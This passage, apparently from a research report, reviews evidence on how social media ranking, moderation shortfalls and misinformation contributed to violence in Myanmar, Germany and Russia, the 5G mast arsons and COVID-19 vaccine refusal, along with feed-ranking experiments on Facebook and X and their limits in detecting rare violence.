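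Amnesty International concludes from such documents that Facebook's algorithms "proactively amplified" incitement against the Rohingya. Such amplification is plausible, but most of the documents Amnesty quotes on ranking date from 2019 and 2020 and describe the company as a whole. The employee who wrote about viral posts also wrote that "we don't know" what happens in places where people are ready to believe the worst about a vulnerable ethnic group.

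One activist's account from Myanmar itself fits the mechanism. After the Mandalay riots, Facebook supported a local campaign against hate speech by releasing stickers with messages such as "Think before you share", which users could put on hateful posts. The activist, who had promoted the campaign, told Amnesty that the software counted each sticker as a sign of enjoyment and showed the posts to more people. Nobody seems to have measured the stickers' effect.

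The shortage of moderators is much easier to document. In mid-2014 Facebook had one Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar, based in Dublin. The journalists Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang found that it had five for about 18 million users in April 2018. Facebook has never disclosed how many it employed during the violence of 2017.

Users' reports therefore achieved little. One Rohingya teacher told Amnesty International that he had reported posts more than 100 times since 2014 without result. In June 2017 a Facebook delegation told Rio that reviews took six hours on average. She and her colleagues tested this and found that most took more than 48 hours, if they happened at all. The UN mission reported a post attacking a man who had allegedly helped its investigators. Commenters on the post were calling for his death. Facebook replied four times that the post broke no rule, and removed it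 only after the mission went through a personal contact. Months later the mission found at least 16 copies still online.

More moderators could have removed many such death threats. They would have had more trouble with a general's claim that the Rohingya did not exist as a people, or with a celebrity page that the army secretly ran, unless somebody traced its owners. A different ranking system would have shown hateful posts to fewer people, but people would still have seen them on pages they followed. The propaganda was probably a more important cause than the shortage of moderators or the ranking system, because those mainly affected how far it spread.

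### What Facebook admitted and how it defended itself

The UN investigators varied in how strongly they described social media's role. In March 2018 the mission's chairman, Marzuki Darusman, said that social media had played a "determining role", according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). The mission's report that September was more careful, and seems the better guide. It called the role "significant" and judged the link between hate speech and real violence "more than circumstantial", but also asked for an independent and thorough examination of how far Facebook posts had led to violence.

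Facebook admitted in August 2018 that it had been "too slow to act" (Opinio Juris, *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’*, 2018). On the day the UN fact-finding mission first released its findings, the company banned the commander-in-chief, the army's television network and dozens of pages and accounts with almost 12 million followers.

That November, Warofka (2018), a Facebook product policy manager, made a fuller admission in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*. He wrote that before 2018 "we weren't doing enough" to stop people using the platform to incite violence. He said the company had since hired 99 reviewers who were native speakers of Myanmar's languages. He also said hateful posts were harder for software to detect because most people in Myanmar typed with Zawgyi, a local way of encoding Burmese letters, instead of the international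 standard.

As evidence of progress, Warofka reported that Facebook had acted against about 64,000 pieces of hate speech in Myanmar in the third quarter of 2018. It had found 63 per cent of them before anybody complained, up from 13 per cent at the end of 2017. These percentages exclude hate speech that neither software nor users caught. An internal estimate from 2019 suggested that Facebook acted against only about 2 per cent of hate speech across the whole platform.

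The defence of Facebook rests partly on conditions in Myanmar. BSR stressed the country's weak rule of law, long-standing prejudices and inexperienced users, and quoted an interviewee who said, "Facebook isn't the problem; the context is the problem." It also credited the site with a large increase in free expression. Activists used it to organise peaceful protests, and ordinary people could get poor public services fixed by complaining about them. BSR wrote that the relationship between posts and offline harm was "not fully understood".

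This assessment can't settle the matter. BSR's *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar* (2018) explains that Facebook paid for the work, though BSR kept editorial control, and that the consultants deliberately looked forward instead of investigating the past. *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), published on the international law blog Opinio Juris, objected that news outlets had presented the assessment as an admission of fault, when its findings gave a different picture. Amnesty is a campaigning organisation that wants Meta, Facebook's parent company, to compensate the Rohingya. When it asked what the company had done before 2017 to stop its software from amplifying hatred, Meta declined to discuss that period because of the lawsuits against it.

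Rohingya claimants began civil cases in Britain and the United States in December 2021, and in September 2022 Amnesty counted at least three active cases seeking a remedy from Meta. Judges could decide these cases without considering whether Facebook made the violence worse, because American law largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post, and courts can also reject claims filed too late.

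### Outages in Germany and early users in Russia

Nobody can observe what would have happened in Myanmar in 2017 without Facebook. Amnesty draws support from a study of the 1994 Rwandan genocide, which found that killings were 65 to 77 per cent higher in villages that could receive a radio station broadcasting hatred of the Tutsi. That figure comes from a 2012 draft by the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott. In the published 2014 version, he attributes about a tenth of the overall violence to the station. He could compare villages with and without reception because hills blocked the signal in some places, but no such comparison is available for Facebook in Myanmar.

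For social media, one of the best-known attempts to isolate the effect is *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), by the economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz. They studied 3,335 attacks on refugees in Germany during the refugee crisis of the mid-2010s, ranging from vandalism to arson and assault. For each week they counted posts about refugees on the Facebook page of Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a right-wing party. For each town they estimated how many people used Facebook, and the party's page in particular. In simplified form, they estimated:

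attacks in a town in a given week = β × (posts that week × the town's Facebook use) + town effect + week effect

The town effect removes lasting differences between towns, such as one town always being more violent, and the week effect removes the influence of news that affects the whole country equally. The coefficient β then measures whether attacks rise more in heavy-use towns than in light-use towns when anti-refugee posts increase, and Müller and Schwarz found that they do.

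Bad news about refugees might anger people more in towns where the AfD was popular, even without Facebook. To test this, Müller and Schwarz used outages of Facebook and of local internet connections, which were technical failures unrelated to refugees. If the news alone were driving the attacks, the pattern should have persisted during the outages, but it disappeared.

The effect was moderate. A calculation in an early draft suggested that cutting the anti-refugee posts would have reduced attacks by roughly 13 per cent. In 2018, *The New York Times* reported a much larger figure, about 50 per cent more attacks where Facebook use was one standard deviation above the national average. That figure is weaker evidence that Facebook use caused attacks, because it compares places that may differ in many other ways.

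The outages are a limited test. They were few and short, so we can't learn from them what years of exposure do to a person's beliefs. They may have delayed some attacks rather than prevented them. A local internet failure also cuts off news sites and messaging services, not just Facebook.

Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov, Ruben Enikolopov and Maria Petrova studied VK, Russia's most popular social network, over a longer period in *Social Media and Xenophobia* (2019). VK's founder, Pavel Durov, attended St Petersburg State University, and many of the first users were students there who invited friends from home. Cities that happened to send more students there in Durov's years than in the years just before or after adopted VK earlier and had more users long afterwards. That difference in timing shouldn't otherwise affect hate crime, so the economists could use it to separate VK's influence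 from other differences between cities.

More VK users led to more ethnic hate crimes, but only in cities where nationalist feeling had been strong before VK existed, as measured by votes for a nationalist party in 2003. An average effect for all of Russia would therefore mean little. The increase was larger for crimes with several attackers, which suggests that the network helped people find accomplices. VK also seemed to have made young and less educated people more hostile to other ethnic groups, according to a separate survey that let respondents reveal xenophobic views without openly admitting them.

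The Russian result depends on the assumption that the students' home cities didn't differ in other relevant ways. VK may also have made hate crimes easier for monitors to hear about, although it is hard to see why that would happen only in nationalist cities. Both studies compare more exposure to a platform with less, so they can't separate the effect of ranking from the effect of connecting people. Experiments that changed people's feeds test ranking more directly.

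Together with the Rwandan study, the German findings make it likely that Facebook contributed to the violence in Myanmar, but they don't show how much. Germany had working police and a free press, and its government was not trying to expel the refugees. In Myanmar the authorities spread the hatred themselves, which could have made each post more persuasive. It could also have made Facebook less necessary, because soldiers act on orders.

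### From an army to a small group

The relevant finding for the threat model is social media's effect on motivation. The attackers in Germany and Russia were mostly individuals and small groups, like the people in the model, and social media seems to have made some of them more willing to act. The Mandalay riots suggest the same about Myanmar, though with weaker evidence. All of these attacks fell far short of mass harm. Someone who sets fire to a refugee hostel because of what they saw on Facebook may be no closer to wanting thousands of deaths, and no study here measures that rarer desire.

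In the invented example at the start of this account, a degraded information environment makes ten times as many people willing to cause mass harm. The German calculation suggests a much smaller change, in the tens of per cent at most, and for much less extreme acts. The pattern in Russia suggests that the change is concentrated where hatred is already common, so a national average could hide a few places where it is large.

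The Myanmar case has no parallel to AI equipping a small group, because the army already had soldiers, weapons and a chain of command, and it didn't need Facebook to learn how to burn villages. Local civilians joined some of the attacks with knives and guns, but alongside troops. A small group with the same hatred of the Rohingya could have killed people, but it couldn't have driven the Rohingya out of northern Rakhine.

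The propaganda also took an organisation with hundreds of staff, which few small groups could match unless AI swarms let them do the same work with far fewer people. The propaganda's audience included soldiers, and any soldiers it made more willing to kill already had the means to do so.

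## COVID-19: false beliefs, mast fires and refused vaccines

In early 2020, people began claiming online that 5G, then the newest mobile phone network, caused COVID-19 or made it worse. That April, attackers in Britain and several other countries set fire to phone masts. In 2021, alarming stories on Facebook may have kept millions of Americans from getting vaccinated.

In the mast fires, false beliefs moved individuals and small groups to act, as in the German attacks on refugees. The missed vaccinations are relevant to a later stage, when society responds to an attack.

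### How the 5G claim spread

Activists were organising protests against 5G before the pandemic. Langguth, Filkuková and colleagues (*COVID-19 and 5G conspiracy theories*, 2022) searched a large archive of tweets and found that the first one linking 5G to the outbreak, dated 21 January 2020, got little reaction. Of the 37 earliest accounts that promoted the link, 27 also voiced opposition to vaccines and to 5G, so the claim seems to have grown out of an existing movement.

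The 5G conspiracy theory had several versions, some of which contradicted one another. In one, 5G radiation weakened the immune system. In another, 5G was killing people directly and the pandemic was a cover story. Both made phone masts look like a threat to life, so someone who believed either could see burning a mast as self-defence.

Videos seem to have carried the claim to a wider public. In a 30-minute recording that appeared on YouTube on 28 March, soon after European governments restricted public life, a man said he had run a large business unit at the phone company Vodafone. *The Guardian* later identified him as an evangelical pastor who had worked there in sales for less than a year. YouTube deleted the video on 2 April, but people uploaded it again elsewhere and shared the links on Twitter. Celebrities and religious leaders also spread the claim on Facebook, according to earlier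 research cited in *Detecting nuance in conspiracy discourse*. Traditional news media played almost no part until the fires started.

Some people also stood to make money. A British company sold a USB stick as protection against 5G for about 350 dollars, and a YouTube channel that spread conspiracy theories had advertised such sticks since October 2019. Unlike advertising income, sales of protective equipment depend on viewers being afraid.

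The first wave of at least ten arson attacks on masts came on the weekend of 3 April, in Britain, the Netherlands and New Zealand. Langguth and colleagues cite counts of 77 arson attacks in Britain by 7 May and 121 by 2 July, as well as 273 British incidents, most of them minor, in which people harassed or attacked technicians. In Peru, villagers seized eight technicians on 10 June and, according to local media, demanded the removal of every antenna in the village.

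The mast fires fell far short of mass harm. British officials warned that the fires had disrupted emergency services, but the attackers damaged equipment rather than killing people. Unlike Aum Shinrikyo, the attackers needed almost no knowledge or skill, so they could act within days of coming to believe the false claims.

Nobody knows who started most of the fires, so their motives have to be partly inferred. The timing fits the 5G claim, and the people who harassed British technicians and those who kidnapped Peruvian ones said 5G was the reason. But arsonists had already attacked telecommunications equipment in Germany between 2013 and 2019, possibly because they opposed wireless technology. The pandemic may have given some opponents who already wanted to attack such equipment a more urgent reason to do so.

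### Who moved from belief to support for violence

Few people who linked 5G to COVID-19 set fire to phone masts. In a British survey in May 2020, more than 20 per cent of respondents agreed at least a little that 5G caused the virus, but the survey had four answers for agreeing and only one for disagreeing. In a more balanced Norwegian survey that April, 2.4 per cent agreed with a milder statement, that 5G affected the spread of COVID-19, and 0.7 per cent agreed fully. If 0.7 per cent of Britain's roughly 53 million adults were equally convinced, there were about 370,000 firm believers, and the 121 fires amount to one for every 3,000 of them. This ratio is rough, because one person may have lit several fires and several people may have lit one together.

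In *Pylons ablaze*, Jolley and Paterson (2020) studied how believers who supported the violence differed from other believers. On 10 April 2020 they surveyed 601 British volunteers, who rated their belief in the 5G claim and how angry they felt at that moment. The volunteers then read a short news passage about the mast fires and rated, from 1 to 7, how justified the fires were and how likely they were to do something similar. Finally, they rated their paranoia, meaning their sense that others intended to harm them personally.

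People who believed the claim more strongly tended to find the fires more justified, with a correlation of 0.53 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation between belief and willingness to take part was 0.31. Average willingness was only 1.23, barely above the lowest possible answer, "very unlikely", so this second correlation comes mostly from the few people who gave a higher answer.

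Jolley and Paterson propose that belief makes people angry and that anger then makes violence seem justified, particularly to paranoid people. Their data support this only weakly. With each extra point of belief, people rated violence as 0.44 points more justified, but anger accounted for only about 0.01 of those points. It accounted for more among the most paranoid people, but still very little. Jolley and Paterson suggest that anger at a particular group might matter more than the general anger they measured.

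They also found a result more relevant to the threat model: belief in the 5G claim was practically uncorrelated with support for violence in general (0.03 and −0.04). Believers' support for violence was specific to the supposed cause of the pandemic, as one would expect if the belief itself motivated it, so they were apparently not just aggressive people who had found a pretext. But the survey was done at a single point in time, so it can't rule out that people who already hated phone masts adopted the claim because it justified attacking them.

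### From misleading stories to missed vaccinations

Loomba, de Figueiredo and colleagues ran a randomised experiment in Britain and the United States in September 2020, before any vaccine was widely available (*Measuring the impact of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on vaccination intent*, 2021). Some participants saw social media posts with false or misleading claims about COVID-19 vaccines, and others saw factual posts. Relative to the factual posts, the misinformation lowered the share who would "definitely" accept a vaccine by 6.2 percentage points in Britain (95 per cent interval 3.9 to 8.5) and 6.4 points in the United States (4.0 to 8.8). Posts that sounded scientific were associated with larger declines.

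Heidi Larson, one of the authors, cautioned that the study could not replicate a real social media platform (Imperial College London's *Exposure to misinformation could make people refuse a COVID-19 vaccine*), where people choose whom to follow and scroll past most of what they see. The experiment measured how misinformation affects people who look at it, but not how many people would look at it on a platform.

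Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, treated the harm a story does as the number of people who see it multiplied by its average effect on each. With invented numbers, a hoax that reaches a million people and deters 15 in every 1,000 from getting vaccinated deters 15,000, while a misleading story that deters only 3 in 1,000 but reaches 100 million deters 300,000.

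Two experiments with 18,725 Americans in total measured the effect of vaccine content per viewer. In the first, 8,603 people saw either a neutral post or one of 40 items that fact-checkers had debunked. Seeing a single debunked item lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 points on average (VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation*). The second tested 90 widely shared articles on 10,122 people. How strongly a headline implied that the vaccine harmed health consistently predicted its effect. Once the analysis accounted for that, whether the headline was false made no significant difference.

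Allen and colleagues then used ratings by ordinary people and a machine-learning model to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links that circulated on Facebook in the first three months of 2021. According to Facebook's own data, the links were viewed 2.7 billion times, and those flagged by fact-checkers received 0.3 per cent of the views. A single headline from a mainstream outlet, about a doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination, had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together (MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024)). The article said that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who see a headline on social media never open the story. In total, unflagged stories that encouraged doubt about vaccines lowered people's intentions to get vaccinated by an estimated 46 times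 as much as flagged falsehoods did.

These stories lowered intentions to vaccinate by an estimated 2.3 percentage points per Facebook user, and Allen and colleagues suggest that about 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated without them. Since 2.3 per cent of Facebook's 233 million American users is 5.4 million people, the 3 million figure implies that a little over half of the lost intentions became missed vaccinations. This step from intentions to vaccinations is the weakest in the estimate, because the experiments measured what people said straight after reading a headline, not what they did weeks later. The estimate also leaves out posts without links, such as videos and photographs, which would make the true effect larger.

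Other experiments found smaller effects. *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries* (Porter, Velez and Wood, 2023), a study of 10,600 people, found that misinformation made beliefs slightly less accurate, by 0.09 points on a four-point scale, but found no evidence that it changed intentions to get vaccinated. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) describes three experiments in which a single true or false item had no significant effect on willingness to get vaccinated. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes that misinformation's average effect on intentions is small.

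These results conflict less than they seem to. An experiment with a few thousand people could miss a difference of 1.5 points, yet a difference that size could affect a great many people on a platform with 233 million users. There is less evidence on what people actually did. A systematic review, *The Prevalence, Features, Influencing Factors, and Solutions for COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation*, found four studies in which more misinformation went with lower vaccine uptake, but people who already distrust vaccines also seek out and share such material, so we can't tell from a correlation which came first. Misleading stories probably prevented some vaccinations, but 3 million is better read as an order of magnitude than as a count.

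### Distrust as a multiplier of harm

The expected harm from an attack is its probability multiplied by the damage it would do. Uplift and motivation raise the probability, while distrust raises the damage by weakening the ability to respond, even if it motivates no one to attack. A weaker ability to respond is the second half of the definition of "risk factor" that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen use.

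After a chemical release, the harm depends largely on how many people fail to take shelter. If compliance with a warning falls by a ninth, from 90 to 80 per cent, the share of people exposed doubles from 10 to 20 per cent.

A contagious disease can be more sensitive still, because it has a threshold. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each infected person would infect 3 others in an unprotected population, and that a vaccine stops 90 per cent of infections. If a share *v* of the population takes it, each case leads on average to

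R = 3 × (1 − 0.9 × *v*)

new cases. With 75 per cent vaccinated, R is 0.975 and the outbreak slowly dies out. If vaccination is 2.3 points lower, the size of Allen and colleagues' estimate, R is about 1.04 and the outbreak grows. After ten rounds of infection, the number of new cases per round has fallen by about a fifth in the first population and risen by more than two fifths in the second. Far from the threshold, the same 2.3 points would matter much less. At 50 per cent vaccinated the outbreak grows quickly either way.

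*What Arguments against COVID-19 Vaccines Run on Facebook in Poland* recounts the closest thing to a real example, a measles outbreak in Samoa. In July 2018 two children died after nurses mistakenly mixed their vaccine with the wrong substance. Local opponents of vaccination became more active on Facebook, and measles vaccination coverage fell to 31 per cent. The outbreak began in September 2019 and caused more than 5,000 cases and 83 deaths in a population of 200,000. It ended once 95 per cent of those eligible had been vaccinated. Because the two deaths were real, many parents would probably have hesitated even without Facebook. But the outbreak did this much damage even though it was natural and a vaccine already existed, and someone who released a disease deliberately could choose a place and time where trust was low.

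*The strength of conspiracy beliefs versus scientific information* cites research finding that people who held more COVID-19 conspiracy beliefs also followed containment rules less, partly because they had less trust in the government, the health system and its experts. This non-compliance matters most in the first weeks of an attack with an unfamiliar disease, when no vaccine exists and officials can do little except issue instructions.

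### Older distrust and widespread compliance

One objection is that social media is blamed for distrust with older causes. Opposition to both vaccines and mobile networks predates the pandemic. Guess, Nyhan and colleagues analysed Americans' web browsing from October 2016 to February 2019 and estimated that 18.5 per cent of people came across vaccine-sceptical pages in a year. The people who refused a vaccine in 2021 therefore included many who had already seen such arguments or had reasons of their own. This objection limits how much of the total distrust the stories of 2021 can explain, but it doesn't weaken the evidence from randomised experiments, because chance decided who saw which headline.

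Another reply is that most people cooperated. *Media use and vaccine resistance* reports an American survey in which about 70 per cent of regular Facebook users had been vaccinated or planned to be and 19 per cent refused, much like the public as a whole. Among those who used Facebook and no other listed source, the figures were 53 and 32 per cent. People who rely on one source may differ in other ways, so Facebook may not be the reason for the gap. Still, the figures make a general collapse of trust look unlikely. But a minority who refuse vaccination can be enough to keep an outbreak of a contagious disease going, especially if they live near one another.

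### What AI could add

The 5G claim spread before chatbots were in wide use. Daniel Thilo Schroeder, who worked on the 5G study with Langguth, argues that AI swarms could now cause similar episodes on a much larger scale (SINTEF's *Researcher warns against the influence of malicious AI swarms* (2026)). His warning is based on what the technology can do, not on measurements of AI-made health claims. Researchers would also find such claims harder to measure now because, he says, the major platforms have closed the data access that made the 5G study possible.

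The 2020 data give his warning some support. The 5G claim first spread through many separate tweets, each with relatively few retweets, rather than through one widely shared message. A swarm could imitate that pattern by having each account post something different. Langguth and colleagues found no surge in tweets promoting the claim just before the attacks, except in South Africa, and they doubt that watching Twitter would have given any warning of them.

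The vaccine evidence suggests that a larger supply of false stories would do little harm by itself, because few people saw the existing ones. AI would do more harm if it brought such stories to a large audience, or if it helped popular outlets and accounts write more alarming headlines about real events. Fact-checkers would struggle to flag those headlines, because many would contain no false statement.

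## Experiments that changed people's social media feeds

Researchers can test how a feed's ranking affects attitudes by changing it for randomly chosen users and leaving it alone for others. A later difference in attitudes between the two groups should then come from the feed. The hate crime studies couldn't isolate ranking this way. Large changes to the feed on Facebook and Instagram had almost no effect on political attitudes. Two experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects, though on different attitudes. None of the experiments measured violence.

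### Three changes to the feed in the 2020 US election

Academics and Meta researchers ran a series of experiments together around the US presidential election of November 2020. They recruited volunteers through invitations at the top of users' feeds. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta couldn't block publication, but the company was closely involved in choosing the questions and methods. Michael Wagner, a professor who monitored the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence (quoted in Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*).

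In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a feed that put the newest posts first, from 24 September to 23 December 2020. These users spent much less time on the two platforms and more on TikTok and YouTube, which also use ranking algorithms, so they still saw some ranked content. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. The new feed had no detectable effect on affective polarisation, disagreement over policy or knowledge of the campaign.

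In *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), Guess and other colleagues also report removing all reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds for three months. They drew on 193,880 people who had agreed to take part, 1.3 per cent of those who saw the invitation. Without reshares, users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, clicked on less partisan news and knew less about current events. Iyer notes that the researchers detected no change in polarisation, confidence in political institutions or support for political violence. Of the outcomes measured in these three experiments, support for violence is the closest to motivation, but agreeing with a survey statement about violence is very different from wanting to commit it.

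*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea of echo chambers, in which people hear mostly from others who agree with them. The experiment had 23,377 participants and ran for the same three months. For about half of them, the researchers ranked posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in the feed. These participants saw an average of 92 such posts a day, compared with 143 for those with the usual feed.

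The table shows how each experiment changed the sources of what people saw on Facebook.

| Feed | From like-minded sources | From sources with the opposite leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Usual ranking | 53.7% | 20.7% |
| Newest posts first | 48.1% | 18.7% |
| No reshared posts | 51.1% | 19.7% |
| Like-minded sources moved down | 36.2% | 27.9% |

Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable effect on any of eight outcomes, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Their estimates ruled out changes of 0.12 standard deviations or more (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average). If scores follow a bell curve, an increase of 0.12 standard deviations would move the average person from the 50th to about the 55th percentile.

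One likely reason for the null results is that political posts made up only about 7 per cent of what a typical Facebook user saw. People got most of their political information elsewhere, so even a large change to the feed altered little of it. Removing political adverts for the six weeks before the election also made no detectable difference to attitudes in an experiment with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users (*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*).

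These results are evidence against the idea that a ranked feed steadily polarises most of its users, at least over three months. They are weaker evidence about the effects of the years of use before the experiments. Nyhan and colleagues also caution that showing people more like-minded content might raise polarisation more than showing them less would lower it. For ethical reasons, they tested only a reduction.

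### Emergency measures during the experiments

Meta changed Facebook's ranking while the experiments were running. After the election it introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures meant to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, object that Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with this altered ranking and did not report the changes. Using other data from Meta, they estimate that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent in a period that began on 3 November and covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days.

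In the experiment, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. As a rough illustration, suppose the measures lowered the ranked feed's share by 24 per cent throughout and didn't affect the chronological feed. Without them, the ranked feed's share would have been 0.591 ÷ 0.76, or about 78 per cent of the chronological feed's, and the gap would have been 22 per cent instead of 41. The correction would be smaller if the measures worked for only part of the experiment. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently, so their figures don't combine exactly.

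Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. Bagchi and colleagues consider this acknowledgment insufficient because the comparison feed changed partway through the experiment.

The objection weakens the finding that ranking reduces misinformation more than it weakens the null results on attitudes. People with the chronological feed saw far more untrustworthy content than those with the ranked feed, and whatever the reason for that gap, they didn't become detectably more polarised. But the experiment can't show what Facebook's ordinary ranking would have done in those weeks. Nyhan and colleagues also assessed all their attitude outcomes after the election, when Facebook's measures may have made both groups' feeds calmer.

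### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) moved only the posts they thought most likely to polarise people. Participants installed a browser extension that reordered their X feed as it loaded, so the researchers didn't need X's cooperation. They used a large language model to check each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for violence, and counted a post as hostile if it had at least four.

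The experiment took place in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 American participants and lasted ten days. For the first three days, the extension left participants' feeds unchanged. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts down for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

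*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), a preprint, reports that people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 points warmer at the end than their control group (95 per cent interval 0.15 to 4.06), while people who saw more felt 2.48 points colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to at least three years of rising hostility between supporters of the two American parties. That comparison makes the effect sound more certain than it is, because both intervals nearly reach zero. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows whether the change lasted. Anger shifted by about 5 points out of 100 while people were scrolling, but the researchers could no longer detect that difference in the final survey.

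The first group saw 91 per cent fewer hostile posts than its control group, and the second saw only 23 per cent more, yet the two groups' feelings changed by about the same amount. Adding hostile posts may therefore have a stronger effect than removing them, although the confidence intervals are too wide to be sure. Nyhan and colleagues suspected the same of like-minded content.

The design of the X experiment probably explains much of why its results differed from the Facebook results. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all the hostile posts from one group's feeds. Nyhan and colleagues reduced uncivil content only from 3.15 to 2.81 per cent of what people saw, because they targeted content by its source rather than its tone. Politics also made up about a third of the posts X users saw, far more than Facebook users saw, partly because the researchers had screened out X users whose feeds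 contained almost none.

### Switching X's own algorithm on and off

X's real algorithm does many things besides promoting hostile posts. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested it by randomly assigning 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed in the summer of 2023 and paying them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

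Switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to find the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these opinions, and neither switch changed affective polarisation.

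Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed about 27 per cent more posts from political activists than the chronological feed did, and 58 per cent fewer from news organisations. Some people who got the algorithm started following conservative activists. If they had gone back to the chronological feed, they would still have seen those activists' posts, because that feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows. Someone who has used the algorithm for years keeps following the accounts it helped them find, so turning it off has less effect than turning it on did.

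The same process may have weakened the Facebook experiments, because participants given a chronological feed kept the friends, pages and groups they had collected under the ranked one. It would also help explain why a 2018 experiment in which people left Facebook altogether did reduce political polarisation.

Only 1,206 people in the X study had been using the chronological feed, and they had chosen it over the default. They may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, which could also explain the asymmetry. The effects came mainly from Republicans and independents. X may also have changed its algorithm since 2023. The overall shift in opinion was 0.12 standard deviations, about the smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out for their outcomes, so the two studies disagree less than they appear to when one is described as finding effects and the other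 as finding none.

### YouTube and viewers who were already looking

Gauthier and colleagues write that earlier studies of YouTube's algorithm found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which an algorithm increasingly shows people what they already agree with. This counts somewhat against a stronger claim about ranking, that YouTube's recommendations lead ordinary viewers to extremist material one video at a time, because that process would normally involve such narrowing. But filter bubbles and extremism are different things, and if this happens to very few people, it could be hard to see in data about typical viewers.

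To test the claim, researchers have to separate people who found extremist videos through recommendations from people who were already looking for them. Subscribing to a channel or following a link from another site suggests that a viewer wanted the material. But this evidence is hard to interpret because, as the X experiment shows, an algorithm can influence whom people choose to follow, and their later viewing then looks like their own choice.

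Counting every subscriber to an extremist channel as someone who sought it out can understate the role of recommendations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 of every 100 views come from subscribers. If recommendations introduced a third of those subscribers to the channel, and they watch as much as the others, subscribers who sought it out account for only 60 of the 100 views. A study that begins after people have subscribed would miss those introductions.

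Recommendations could also matter for people who were already looking for hateful content. Someone who already hates a group is probably closer to violence than an average viewer, so a little encouragement might have more effect on them. This is consistent with the Russian hate crime results, in which social media increased attacks only where nationalism was already strong.

### How a null average can hide rare violence

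Nearly all of these results are averages over thousands of people, whereas the threat model concerns very few people. In late 2020 Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States. If its usual feed made one user in a million willing to commit serious violence and had no effect on anyone else, there would be 231 such people, enough to matter a great deal to public safety.

The experiment by Nyhan and colleagues would almost certainly have missed them. About 11,700 of its participants had the usual feed, so the chance that this group included even one affected person was about 1.2 per cent. The chance was probably lower than that, because someone planning violence seems unlikely to volunteer to share their activity with researchers. Even if the group had included one such person, and that person had moved from 0 to 100 on an attitude scale, the group's average would have risen by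 less than 0.01 points.

Even if a careful search found no violent people among the 11,700, that would prove little. The true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 3,900, the upper limit of a 95 per cent interval under a common rule that divides 3 by the number of people when there are no cases. Among all American Facebook users, that rate would mean some 59,000 violent people.

A much larger experiment could in principle detect an effect on violence. If one person in a million would commit violence with one feed and two in a million with another, researchers would need about 23.5 million people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The two groups together would include a fifth of Facebook's American users.

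A small effect on everyone could also change the number of extreme people. Suppose that willingness to commit violence follows a bell curve, and that only people above a fixed threshold, currently one in a million, act on it. If everyone's willingness rises by 0.03 standard deviations, the number above the threshold rises by about 16 per cent. If it rises by 0.12, the number rises by about 80 per cent. Most of the estimates in the like-minded experiment were no larger than 0.03 standard deviations, and the researchers couldn't distinguish them from zero.

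Nobody knows whether willingness follows a bell curve that far from the average, and it may have little to do with affective polarisation. The calculation shows only that finding no average effect rules out very little. The experiments would have missed a slight reduction in violence as easily as a slight increase.

### What could count against the claim

The same reasoning makes the claim that feeds cause rare violence hard to refute. A defender can answer every null result by saying that the effect occurs in people too rare for the sample to include. This may be true, but then the attitude experiments can't do much to support the claim either. Piccardi and colleagues showed that hostile posts make people feel colder towards the other party, but connecting that coldness to an attack would require separate evidence.

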